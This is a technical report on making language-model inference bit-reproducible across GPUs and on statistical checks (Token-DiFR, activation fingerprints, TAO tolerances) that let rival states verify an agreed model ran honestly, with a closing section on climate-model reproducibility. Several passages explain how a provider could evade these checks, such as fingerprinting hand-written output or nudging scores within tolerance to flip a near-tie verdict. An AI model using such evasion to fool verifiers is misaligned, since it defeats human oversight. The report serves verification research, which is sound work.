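Both vLLM and SGLang now offer a deterministic mode, which the operator has to switch on. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, outputs in this mode do not depend on batch size or the order of requests. vLLM's developers still label the feature beta and warn that it may reduce speed. The documentation once required an H100 or newer Nvidia chip but now also covers the A100 generation and some AMD and Intel chips. The developers have tested the mode on large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When chips split the sums within a layer, vLLM adds their partial totals in a fixed order. The guarantee does not yet cover partial totals whose size in memory is not a multiple of 16 bytes, but none of the tested models has this problem.

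In 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models and could split the sums within a layer across at most two GPUs. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now includes instructions for a mixture-of-experts model and lists support for Huawei's Ascend chips. The conditions for determinism depend on the attention library. For example, the server can reuse cached results and remain deterministic with FlashAttention 3 but not with FlashInfer.

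SGLang can also repeat random choices. It uses the seed to compute a noise value for each candidate token, adds the noise to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is distributed so that each token is picked with its assigned probability. Because the noise is computed from the seed, other requests cannot change the choice.

PyTorch, the library that both programs are built on, offers a narrower guarantee. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), last updated in May 2026, describes a setting that replaces nondeterministic operations with deterministic ones and stops with an error if none is available. This makes repeated calls with the same inputs give the same results, but it does not make the kernels batch-invariant. PyTorch's included attention methods are all deterministic for inference, but most are deterministic for training only if the user requests it.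 Different methods can still give different bits, so the agreed specification has to name one.

PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with the same seeds. Two states that want to repeat a log check years later would therefore have to archive the exact software, including the GPU driver. Yang and colleagues note that the driver sometimes translates a kernel into final machine code when the program loads, so a driver update can change the output bits even if the program hasn't changed.

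## Can chips from different makers produce the same bits?

Chips of different designs usually give different bits. For example, Alves and colleagues got no matching outputs between Nvidia's A100 and H100. The scores differed by only about 0.0000001, but that is enough to change a hash. Their service therefore ties each request to one type of GPU, and anyone who challenges an output has to recompute it on that type.

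Rival states may not use the same chips. State A might use Nvidia chips while State B makes its own. They could still get identical bits by doing standard arithmetic in a fixed order, by calculating in integers, or by writing software that imitates one state's chips on the other's machines. Researchers have used these methods to get identical bits from whole models on several combinations of processors, but not yet on AI chips from two different makers.

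### What differs in the silicon

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, which AI chips do in special circuits that Nvidia calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. Such a matrix unit adds a small group of products to a running total and returns the new total. Software chooses which numbers to send to the unit and when, but it cannot change how the unit adds them.

Most computer arithmetic follows the IEEE 754 standard, which prescribes the rounded result of each addition and multiplication. Matrix units do not follow it. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) explains that rounding after each addition would require relatively expensive circuits, and that AI tolerates rounding errors well enough to work without those circuits. There was probably also no standard for arithmetic that mixes number formats when Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017.

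A matrix unit usually adds a group of products much as a person adds a column of figures on paper. It lines the numbers up with the largest one, cuts off any digits that extend too far to the right, adds what is left, and rounds the total once. The makers chose different group sizes, cut-off points and rounding rules, and they do not publish them. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, worked out AMD's rules by experiment and compared them with Nvidia's. For 16-bit inputs they found:

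| | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI100 | AMD MI300X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products added at once | 8 | 16 | 4 or 2, depending on the format | 8 |
| Binary places kept below the largest number | 24 | 25 | all | 24 |
| When the running total joins | with the products | with the products | with the products | after the products |
| Final rounding | toward zero | toward zero | to the nearest number | to the nearest number |

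A small example shows how these rules can give different results. Suppose the running total is zero, the first two of sixteen products are 2<sup>30</sup> and -2<sup>30</sup>, the ninth is 1, and the rest are zero. The A100 adds the first eight products, which cancel, and then adds the 1, so it returns 1. The H100 aligns all sixteen products to the largest magnitude, 2<sup>30</sup>, which makes the 1 too small to keep, so it returns 0.

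In the second sum, the running total is 16,777,216 and the products are ½, ½ and 1. The A100 drops both halves when it aligns the products with the total. That leaves 16,777,217, which the 32-bit format cannot hold, so the chip rounds it down to 16,777,216. The H100 keeps one more binary place, so it retains the halves. The MI300X adds the products first, gets 2, and then adds the total.

| True sum | A100 | H100 | MI300X |
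| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 16,777,218 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,218 | 16,777,218 |

No two of these chips give the same results for both sums. Chips from the same maker can differ as much as chips from different makers. AMD's MI100 adds each group exactly before rounding, while its successor, the MI200 series, adds 16-bit products in pairs and rounds after every addition. With 8-bit inputs, Nvidia's H100 keeps 13 binary places, while its successor, the B200, keeps 25.

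Chips sold under the same generation name don't always produce the same bits. Cankaya ran the same 1,134-token prompt through a model with 7 billion weights on seven Nvidia products. The two versions of the A100 matched each other, and two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 all matched one another. But the A40 did not match the A100, although Nvidia sells both as part of its Ampere generation.

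Models also need square roots and functions such as exponentials, which turn scores into probabilities. IEEE 754 does not specify exact results for exponentials, so makers can approximate them. Nvidia's chips compute exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots in separate circuits with built-in tables that depend on the chip's architecture. Cankaya found that these circuits always give the same result for the same input but can miss the correctly rounded answer by up to two units in the last digit. Sines and cosines, which many models use to encode each token's position, depend instead on the software library, and different versions can give different values for some inputs.

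Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can make matrix units on different devices produce the same results. The easiest solution, in which both states keep their fast floating-point matrix units and agree only on an order of operations, therefore won't work. Methods that avoid or imitate those units might still work.

### One fixed order on standard arithmetic

IEEE 754 allows only one correct result for each basic operation, so two chips that follow it will agree if they do the same operations in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) uses this fact in RepOps, a library of reproducible kernels. Its protocol for settling disputes between companies that rent out computing power needs RepOps because the companies' machines often differ.

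RepOps multiplies two matrices, A and B, with a simple loop:

```
for each row i of A:              (any order, in parallel)
    for each column j of B:       (any order, in parallel)
        total = 0
        for k = 1, 2, ..., K:     (always in this order)
            total = total + A[i,k] × B[k,j]
        C[i,j] = total
```

Each entry of the result is a separate sum, so the chip can compute many entries at once without changing any of them. Only the additions within an entry have to be done one after another. If the result has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the chip still has a million independent sums to divide among its cores.

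RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials, sines and cosines, because the chips' built-in versions differ. The parties also have to agree whether the chip rounds each product before adding it or rounds only once, after the addition. Yang and colleagues list this choice among those that change the bits.

Arun and colleagues measured how much longer programs took with RepOps than with Nvidia's usual kernels. An overhead of 100 percent means twice the time. They tested DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million weights, and two Llama models with about 1 billion and 8 billion:

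| Task | Overhead on T4 | Overhead on A100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT, inference | 74% | 84% |
| DistilBERT, training | 258% | 312% |
| Llama 1B, inference | 218% | 58% |
| Llama 1B, training | 374% | 67% |
| Llama 8B, inference | not tested | 98% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuning | not tested | 126% |

For matrix multiplication alone, the overhead depended on the size of the matrices:

| Matrices | GPU | Overhead |
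| --- | --- | --- |
| Small (256 by 256) | the tested GPUs | about 200% |
| Large | T4 | about 35% |
| Large | RTX 3090 | 60% to 70% |

Small matrices do worse because they have fewer independent sums, so more of the chip sits idle. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of under 30 percent for large matrices, but the measurements do not support it.

Switching to RepOps would slow normal inference more than these tables suggest, because the kernels it was compared with also ran in 32-bit floating point. RepOps worked only in 32-bit, since fewer chips follow IEEE 754 in 16-bit formats. Companies normally run models in 16 bits or fewer on matrix units, which *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reports are at least ten times as fast as ordinary cores for some calculations on the A100 and H100. A state that switched to RepOps would lose that speed and need twice as much memory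 for the weights as in a 16-bit format. Arun and colleagues could not train the 8-billion-weight model in 32-bit on their GPUs, so they fine-tuned it with a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

Even a twentyfold slowdown would be tolerable for one log a day. The larger problem is that the evidence for RepOps comes almost entirely from Nvidia hardware. Its kernels are written in CUDA, and all four GPUs in the benchmarks were Nvidia's. In a demonstration by Arun and colleagues, some Llama models did give the same results on a CPU (a computer's general-purpose processor) and a GPU. The guarantee covers only programs that run on a single GPU, and they left models that need several to future work.

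RepOps builds on RepDL, a library that Microsoft released in 2023. Arun and colleagues believe RepDL was the first open-source library to make AI kernels reproducible by controlling the order of operations. Yang and colleagues write that it also enforces correct rounding, which requires each function to return the representable number nearest to the exact answer. All machines must therefore return the same result, even for functions whose exact results IEEE 754 does not specify, but they can compute it by different methods.

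A 2024 method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh can produce the same bits on different machines even if they add numbers in different orders. Both parties calculate in 64-bit arithmetic and round each result to 32 bits, which usually removes the differences. If a result is nearly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, the two chips might round it in opposite directions, so the first party records which way it rounded and the second does the same. According to Arun and colleagues, the method slowed the training of a 1.5-billion-weight model by 20 to 40 percent and produced 18 megabytes of rounding records per step. They object that the differences aren't guaranteed to stay small enough for rounding to remove them.

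### Calculating in integers

Integer sums do not depend on the order of addition, so using integers removes the main cause of differences between chips without forcing every chip to add in sequence. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes tritify, an engine that runs language models entirely in integers. Karim's company sells services based on tritify.

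The engine stores each number as an integer code with a scale. With a scale of 1/1,024, for example, the code 1,536 stands for 1.5. The engine converts every weight once, before the model runs, to one of 531,441 levels, which takes about 19 bits. It then multiplies and adds the codes exactly and rescales the results with a fixed rounding rule. It looks up exponentials in a table it builds in advance and calculates square roots with an integer method.

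Karim points out that even without floating point, every machine must use the same integer sizes, rounding, overflow handling, and schedule of operations to produce the same bits. The engine fixes all of these.

Karim tested it on processors of the two main families, ARM and x86, and compared hashes of the results:

| Model | Runs compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (494 million weights) | an Apple ARM processor and an AMD x86 processor | same hash of the scores for 512 tokens |
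| OLMoE-1B-7B (about 7 billion weights) | six machines of both families sharing the work, and one machine alone | same hash |
| GLM-4.5-Air (107 billion weights) | three machines sharing the work, and one machine alone | same hash at all 46 layers |

The first row shows that chips from different makers can produce the same bits for a whole language model, though the model was small and ran on general-purpose processors. The last row shows that the method also works for a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which took up 427 gigabytes in integer form, more than any of the machines could hold in memory.

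The engine is slow. The smallest model took 11.4 seconds to process 512 tokens with all processor cores in use, and 133.7 seconds in the simplest version of the program. GLM-4.5-Air took more than ten minutes, including setup, to answer that the capital of France is Paris. Karim claims no speed advantage over floating point. Karim has shown that a GPU matches the CPU for only one matrix multiplication on an Apple chip, not for a whole model.

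Converting a model to integers also changes it slightly. On 512 tokens of test text, the integer version of the smallest model gave the highest score to the same next token as the original in 509 cases, and in the other three the original's top scores were almost tied. In the first sixteen layers of GLM-4.5-Air, the two versions used the same set of experts in 448 of 480 cases. Karim reports no scores on standard tests, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. The change matters little for mutual checking itself, because both states would adopt the integer version as their model, but they would have to evaluate that version rather than rely on tests of the original.

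Even with integer arithmetic, reproducing the same bits requires a record of how the work was batched. Karim's engine sets the scale of each group of numbers from the largest number in it. Changing the batch can change that largest number, and therefore the scale and the bits. When Karim processed a text all at once and then token by token, the results differed, although the most probable token stayed the same in every case. The ordinary floating-point version Karim used as a reference gave identical results both ways. Setting a separate scale for each token, or fixing the scales in advance, would solve the problem.

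Karim says another program, N. Barry's DetLLM, already does this. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights, entirely in integers, and it produced the same hash on two generations of Nvidia GPU and on CPUs from AMD, Intel and Apple. This is the widest match across chipmakers for a whole model, but the model is very small and all the GPUs were Nvidia's.

Integer circuits can also add floating-point numbers exactly. Yang and colleagues describe the Ozaki scheme, which splits each floating-point number into 8-bit integers and multiplies these on the GPU's integer matrix unit without rounding. Another approach keeps a running total wide enough that no addition needs rounding, which takes 2,098 bits for 64-bit numbers. Both take several times as much computation as ordinary arithmetic. They belong to a family of reproducible summation methods, most of which come from scientific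 computing.

### Imitating one chip on another

Fixing the order of operations or using integer arithmetic requires the prover to change how it runs the model. Emulation lets the prover keep its own chips and software, but the verifier has to write a program that reproduces their rounding errors, which requires knowing exactly how the prover's matrix units work.

Badash and colleagues found this out by running chosen numbers through Nvidia's tensor cores. To measure the precision, they had the chip add two products that cancel, 1 and -1, and a third that they made smaller and smaller. On Ampere chips such as the A100, the third product still affected the result at 2<sup>-24</sup> but was lost below that. Other tests showed which products the chip adds together and when it rounds. The resulting program, Hawkeye, runs on a CPU and matched the GPUs in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16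 matrices. It also reproduced multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Hawkeye covers three Nvidia generations and three number formats, but only matrix multiplication. Badash and colleagues left attention, whole models and other makers' chips to future work.

The rules they recovered do not explain one of their examples. They multiplied two lists of four numbers and got 0 on Nvidia's L40S but 0.0020, roughly the true answer, on the A100, even though they found that the two chips' matrix units have the same structure.

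*MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) modelled the matrix units of ten GPU architectures, eight from Nvidia and two from AMD. Khattak and colleagues later tested AMD's chips independently and found one error in the paper's written description of the MI300 series, which said that the chip keeps 31 binary places at a certain step when it keeps 32. The accompanying program had this detail right.

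Errors of this kind are hard to find because they rarely affect a result. The first version of Khattak and colleagues' own emulator of the MI300 chips failed on one of a million random tests in one common 16-bit format, and it needed four rounds of corrections. The final version passed 10 million tests in each 16-bit format. From this they calculate that, for inputs like those tested, it almost certainly makes fewer than 1.4 errors per million steps. A model with 4 billion weights does roughly 500 million such steps for each token, so an error rate just under that limit would still mean hundreds of wrong steps per token. The real rate may be zero, but the emulator also has to be checked on whole models.

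Cankaya did this for Nvidia's chips with an emulator based on the models of Khattak, Mikaitis, Xie and their colleagues. It runs Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer language model, entirely on a CPU. To reproduce the special circuits for exponentials and square roots, Cankaya ran their possible inputs on real GPUs and saved the results in tables. The table for exponentials takes up 4 gigabytes. The emulator also has to add blocks of products in the same order as each kernel does. In one place, the compiler that translates the kernel into machine code merges a multiplication and an addition so that the chip rounds once instead of twice, and the emulator has to do the same.

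Cankaya compared 71 million intermediate values in an attention block on the A100, using a text of 4,000 tokens, and found no differences. The feed-forward block, the other main part of a layer, matched on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when the GPUs used CUTLASS, an open library from Nvidia. Cankaya also found no differences when running the complete model, from the first layer to the final scores, but tested this only on the A100 with texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

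Most software uses the closed cuBLAS library instead of CUTLASS, and their results can differ considerably. On the L40 with 256 tokens, 71 percent of the values in one matrix multiplication differed. Cankaya therefore catalogued the kernels that cuBLAS uses for each matrix size. With this catalogue, the emulator matched cuBLAS in every test of the feed-forward block except the one on the H100 with 100 tokens. There, 37.9 percent of the values in one multiplication were wrong because cuBLAS used a closed kernel that the emulator did not include. All tests with 250 or more tokens matched.

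A state without Nvidia chips could therefore check some Nvidia results on ordinary processors, though much more slowly than on a GPU. Someone would need a real Nvidia chip to measure the tables and build the catalogue, but the checks themselves would not require one. Cankaya expects the method to work for AMD's chips and for mixture-of-experts models, since the necessary pieces exist, but has not tested it on either.

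### Matches within one maker's range

Yang and colleagues have done the most extensive work on comparing compiled kernels, covering both Nvidia and AMD. They establish equality among each maker's chips, but not between Nvidia's and AMD's.

For example, they compared their open version of cuBLAS with cuBLAS only on the same type of chip, so its matches on Nvidia's GB300, GB200 and H100 do not imply that a GB300 produces the same bits as an H100.

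Yang and colleagues describe each multiplication without naming a machine. They specify where the kernel splits each sum, how many products each instruction adds, and the format in which the kernel stores partial totals. They argue that two machines with the same description should give the same bits, but they lacked the resources to test this. For 16-bit inputs, they also assume that an instruction adds its products exactly and rounds once. Measurements by Khattak and colleagues contradict this for most chips, which cut off digits before adding. This does not matter if two chips cut off digits in the same place, but chips from different makers could follow the same description and still produce different bits, as the A100 and MI300X do on the second sum above.

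Two programs, one for Nvidia's machine instructions and one for AMD's, make it possible to compare compiled kernels without running them. Each program reads the compiled code and traces every output back to its inputs, producing a tree that shows which numbers the kernel adds first. The program treats a + b and b + a as equal, since swapping two numbers does not affect rounding, and reduces the tree to a short signature. Kernels with the same signature give the same bits.

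Yang and colleagues tested this on real hardware, using 51,152 compiled versions of kernels on the GB300 and 4,500 on an AMD chip of the MI300 generation. Whenever the programs classified two kernels as equal, the outputs were identical. They also sometimes classify kernels as different even though their outputs match. Neither program compares Nvidia code with AMD code, so they do not help two states whose chips come from different makers.

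None of these works shows a whole model producing the same bits on an Nvidia GPU and an AMD GPU, and none tests Huawei's Ascend chips, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. SGLang's deterministic mode supports Ascend, but it is designed to make a server repeat its own results, not to match an Nvidia server. To emulate any of these chips, researchers would first have to measure its matrix units as Khattak and colleagues measured AMD's.

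Two states with different AI chips could avoid the problem for the daily log check by running a small integer model on ordinary processors. For a large model that already runs on one state's AI chips, the simplest solution is still for the other state to obtain a few chips of the same type.

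## What can be checked when outputs match only approximately?

Honest runs of the same computation can give different bits, but a verifier can still check whether a difference is within the range expected from honest runs. The verifier first measures how much results vary between acceptable setups, as climate scientists do when they compare a new computer's results with an ensemble of earlier runs, and then looks for outputs that differ by more. Such checks are good at catching a provider that secretly runs a cheaper version of a model. They are weaker against small deliberate changes, and they cannot settle a verdict that was nearly a tie.

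### Checking each choice of token

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduced Token-DiFR, a method that compares the provider's tokens with those the verifier would have chosen. Like SGLang's deterministic mode, it adds noise computed from the seed to each candidate token's score, so two parties who share the seed should pick the same token unless their scores differ.

The check has four steps:

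1. The provider generates a text and gives it to the verifier with the seed.
2. The verifier runs the model once over the prompt and the whole text, which gives the scores of all candidates at every position.
3. At each position, the verifier adds the noise and finds the token with the highest total.
4. The verifier subtracts the total of the token the provider claimed from the total of its own choice.

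The result for one token is

gap = (ℓ<sub>v</sub> + T × g<sub>v</sub>) − (ℓ<sub>c</sub> + T × g<sub>c</sub>)

where v is the verifier's token, c is the claimed token, ℓ is a token's score and g is its noise. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the noise affects the choice. Here is an invented example with T = 1:

| Candidate | Score | Noise | Total | Gap if the provider claims it |
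| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "late" | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5.20 | 0 |
| "early" | 4.60 | 0.58 | 5.18 | 0.02 |
| "missing" | 2.00 | 1.10 | 3.10 | 2.10 |

The verifier would have chosen "late". If the provider claims "early" instead, a small rounding difference could explain the mismatch. Rounding is much less likely to explain a claim of "missing".

The verifier always continues from the provider's text, so one different token does not make all the later ones diverge, whereas in an ordinary rerun it would. Processing a finished text also often has three to five times the throughput of generating one.

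A single gap is rarely conclusive, so the verifier caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs on trusted machines.

### How well it detects changes

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts and report that over 98 percent of tokens matched between an honest provider and the verifier. They then simulated a provider that saves memory by storing each weight in 4 bits (4-bit quantization). With samples of 300 tokens from the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a random 4-bit sample scored higher than a random honest one 99.93 percent of the time. With a single token, the figure was 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. A subtler change, storing the model's cache in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

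Sharing the seed makes cheating harder. Without it, a verifier can only measure how probable the claimed tokens are, and a provider can adjust the temperature until the average looks right. This adjustment reduced the probability check to near chance but did not defeat Token-DiFR, which uses the shared seed.

Mixed hardware weakens detection because it makes honest runs differ more from each other. The next table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the verifier used one H200 chip. The third column shows the gap that only 1 percent of tokens exceeded. The last column counts tokens that were not on the verifier's shortlist of likely candidates, and the third column excludes them.

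| How the provider ran the model | Matching tokens | Gap exceeded by 1% | Not on shortlist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honestly, one H200 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| Honestly, four A100s | 98% | 0.10 | 0.12% |
| Honestly, one A100 | 97% | 0.61 | 0.11% |
| Honestly, one H200 with HuggingFace software | 95% | 2.26 | 0.24% |
| 8-bit cache, one H200 | 96% | 0.52 | 0.40% |
| 4-bit weights, one H200 | 93% | 1.35 | 1.14% |
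| Wrong seed, one H200 | 85% | 4.27 | 0.01% |

The honest run on one A100 had slightly larger gaps than the run with an 8-bit cache, and the honest HuggingFace run had larger gaps than the run with 4-bit weights. A threshold loose enough to accept every honest setup would also accept some altered ones. A run on four A100s matched the verifier much more closely than the run on one, so chip type is not the only cause of the gaps.

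Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace run out of their main set of acceptable setups. Even so, they could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 with 10,000 tokens, whereas a few thousand were enough when provider and verifier used the same setup. Mixing hardware made almost no difference for the two smaller models, which have 8 billion weights each, so the problem depends on the model.

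A high score shows that the provider's setup differs from the verifier's, but not why. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B and found that three diverged noticeably from their reference. Two of the three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested Token-DiFR against attackers who build weights that behave normally at full precision and maliciously after quantization. The method also flagged honest 4-bit models as malicious.

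Averages over thousands of tokens also provide little evidence about any single output. If a state ran the log check honestly all year but altered one day's answer, its average would hardly change.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Comparing tokens usually misses small differences in a model's computation, because slightly different scores usually lead to the same token. Comparing activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each token, is more sensitive. The provider saves a short fingerprint of the activations, and the verifier runs the model over the same text and checks the resulting activations against the fingerprint.

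One such method, TOPLOC, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of computers the organizers did not trust. The organizers used TOPLOC to check the texts these computers generated, which was up to 100 times faster than generating them. According to Karvonen and colleagues, however, TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to catch smaller changes such as quantization.

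Activation-DiFR compresses all the activations at once. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to create the same random matrix P. The provider multiplies P by its activations a, a list of 4,096 or more numbers, to get a fingerprint f = Pa of perhaps eight numbers. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so similar activations have similar fingerprints.

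Activation-DiFR needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights about as reliably as Token-DiFR did with 300. It also required 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. This method, too, works less well when the two parties use different hardware. To detect an 8-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B with high accuracy, the provider had to send about 0.28 bytes per token when both parties used H200s, but 7.25 bytes when the provider used an A100.

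A matching fingerprint shows that the model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. State A could write a reassuring analysis of the log by hand, end it with "consistent", run the agreed model over it, and save the fingerprints, which would match when State B checked them. Fingerprints do remove the financial motive for using a cheaper model, because the provider has to run the right one to produce them. To show that the model also chose the words, the verifier needs a separate check of the sampling, such as Token-DiFR. INTELLECT-2 also checked sampling separately.

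### Error limits for each operation

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a tolerance for each operation in the model instead of one for the final output. A challenger who gets a different result can trace the difference to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and check whether the provider's result is within that operation's tolerance.

They use two kinds of limit. The theoretical limit comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. If a computer adds n numbers x<sub>1</sub>, ..., x<sub>n</sub> one after another, the rounding error is at most

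γ × (|x<sub>1</sub>| + ... + |x<sub>n</sub>|), with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2<sup>-24</sup> in 32-bit arithmetic. For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit is about 0.024. This assumes that every rounding error pushes the sum in the same direction, which almost never happens. If the errors are independent and average zero, a limit of about 0.0015 holds with at least 99.93 percent probability.

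The second kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of Nvidia GPU, and compared the results from every pair of GPUs after each operation. They recorded how the differences were distributed, took the largest values across all pairs and inputs, and multiplied them by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. Honest results from new chips or software can differ by more than the measured limits, so the parties would have to repeat the measurements after such changes.

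The settings TAO requires slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3 percent. Tracing a dispute took the challenger 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once. With the measured limits, 1,000 honest runs produced no false alarms, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent.

Yao and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the limits and adjusted the numbers at every operation to make the model choose a different answer. No attack succeeded against the measured limits, even when they were three times as loose. Up to 2.4 percent of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the probabilistic theoretical limits, and up to 12.6 percent against the worst-case limits.

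These results are less reassuring for close decisions. The attacker had to promote randomly chosen tokens. Even in the easiest fifth of cases for Qwen3-8B, the original answer led the attacker's token by about 18 points on average, making it tens of millions of times as probable. The attacks still reduced the lead by 0.77 points on average, and by 2.05 with the looser limits. The tests also used only 32-bit arithmetic and did not use the fast matrix units that companies normally use.

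### Exact replay or a tolerance?

Karvonen and colleagues agree that comparing outputs exactly is simple if the parties fix the hardware and software and use batch-invariant kernels. They expect statistical checks to remain necessary in other cases, because real services use different chips, custom kernels and varied software, and customers may want to compare companies that share no setup.

Cankaya replies that statistical checks can limit how much information a cheating prover can hide in unexplained variation but cannot reduce it to zero. An exact replay either passes or fails, so the prover cannot attribute a failure to rounding.

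*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) shows that a tolerance for honest differences can also hide errors. Chen studied two kernels that multiply 8-bit integers. The integer sums are exact, so the kernels can differ only in the last stage, which multiplies each sum by two scales and rounds the result to bfloat16. The tolerance was one step between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, the smallest that accepts any honest difference. Chen then planted five kinds of error in the last stage, such as cutting off digits instead of rounding. The checks missed four of the five in all 4,704 tests, because each of those errors moved a result by at most one step. Between 256 and 512, for example, a step is 2, so the checks accept 302 when the correct result is 300. Larger mistakes were easy to see. Giving the kernels different inputs produced differences of tens of thousands of steps.

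Chen removed the need for a tolerance by restricting the scales to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes only a number's exponent, so it adds no rounding error. The two kernels then agreed bit for bit in all 196 layers of the smallest model, up from 8. At three model sizes, they produced identical text for all eight test prompts, up from none. The models' average error in predicting text changed by less than half a percent. But all the tests ran on one GPU, so they do not show that different chips would agree.

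Other work is reducing the number of cases that need a tolerance. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, whose versions of the most demanding kernels give identical bits on different GPU architectures. But nobody has yet got identical bits from a whole model on AI chips from two makers, so Karvonen and colleagues are right that states that insist on using their own chips still need a tolerance.

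The two positions partly reflect the needs of different users. A company's customer mostly wants to know whether the company is serving a cheaper model, which causes large differences in the outputs. Rival states have more to fear from small differences, but they can negotiate their setup in advance. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Cankaya proposes that each side recompute the work on hardware it trusts and cross-check the results with the other. States that can agree on one type of chip for this have little reason to accept approximate matches.

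### A log near the threshold

Suppose the two states use different chips and accept small differences. If the model gives "consistent" a 99 percent probability and "inconsistent" 1 percent, its scores for the two words are 4.6 points apart. A state that reported "inconsistent" would stand out, because only about one token in 500 was nearly that far off in the honest run on one A100.

If the probabilities are 60 and 40 percent, the scores are only 0.41 points apart, well within the range of gaps that honest runs produce on that chip. An attacker who could shift the scores by 0.77 points, as in the tests of TAO, would turn 60 percent into 41 percent and reverse the verdict without exceeding any operation's limit.

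Yao and colleagues suggest that parties agree in advance on a rule for near-ties, but such a rule creates a new borderline. Suppose any probability within 0.001 of one half counts as "inconsistent". If State A computes 0.5010003 and State B computes 0.5009998, the rule applies to State B's result but not to State A's, and the two states disagree again.

The states could instead send the log to human inspectors whenever either result is that close to one half. This would prevent honest disagreements over the rule, but State A could still exploit the tolerance. If its true result were 0.4985, a violation, it could report 0.4992. State B would have to accept the difference, and the case would go to inspectors instead of counting as a violation. With exact replay, State A could report only one number. The verdict would still depend on a difference too small to be strong evidence about the facility,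 so the states might want inspectors to look at such days anyway.

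## What have climate modelling and supercomputing learned about reproducibility?

Climate scientists had to choose between requiring bit-identical results and accepting small differences long before AI developers did. Their programs run on many kinds of supercomputer, and even the smallest rounding difference eventually changes the simulated weather. Modelling centres still require bit-identical results where they can get them, and elsewhere they use statistical tests to decide whether two versions of a program produce the same climate. Other scientific programmers have found ways to add numbers so that the order does not affect the result, and volunteer computing projects have learned to compare results from home computers they cannot trust.

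### Different weather, same climate

A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells and computes how the wind, temperature and moisture in each cell change over many short time steps. The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that small differences between two states grow until the states have little in common.

A simple formula behaves the same way, if its value at each step is treated as the weather and its long-run average as the climate. The formula repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If two runs start one ten-millionth apart, the difference doubles on average at each step, so after about 25 steps the two values are unrelated. Yet for nearly every starting value, the long-run average is one half.

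In *Nine time steps*, Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how quickly this happens in the Community Earth System Model (CESM), developed mainly at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). They ran the model twice, changing the starting temperatures in one run by about 10<sup>-14</sup> of a degree. After ten steps, or five simulated hours, the global averages of nearly all the atmospheric variables agreed to only a few digits.

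Modelling centres still want bit-for-bit identical output when nothing relevant has changed, partly because long simulations run as a series of separate jobs. Each job saves its final state, and the next one continues from there. If a programmer forgets to save one variable, the next job drifts from the path it should have followed, and the result soon looks like ordinary chaos. Comparing bits exposes the mistake at once. UCAR, the consortium that manages NCAR, tells users to run the model for a year twice, as separate jobs, and check that the atmospheric output for the last month matches bit for bit.

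Identical bits also simplify debugging. If a programmer reorganizes some code and the output bits stay the same, colleagues can usually accept the change without further study. But a new machine, a new compiler or a harmless change in the order of operations often changes the bits. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) reports that in such cases CESM's developers typically used to simulate 400 years on the new machine, compare the results with those from a trusted machine, and ask a senior climate scientist to approve them. The simulations took a lot of computing time, and the approval was subjective.

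### Comparing how fast differences grow

Rosinski and Williamson proposed a much quicker test in 1997. They reasoned that moving a model to another machine should change only its rounding, so the two machines' results should diverge no faster than those of two runs on one machine with almost identical starting conditions.

UCAR's *How do I verify that my port of the CCM* applies this rule to an older NCAR atmosphere model. The tester runs the model twice on a trusted machine, changing the starting values very slightly in the second run, and records how fast the two runs separate. The tester then runs the unchanged model on the new machine and compares the result with the first trusted run. If these two runs separate faster than the trusted pair did, something other than rounding has changed.

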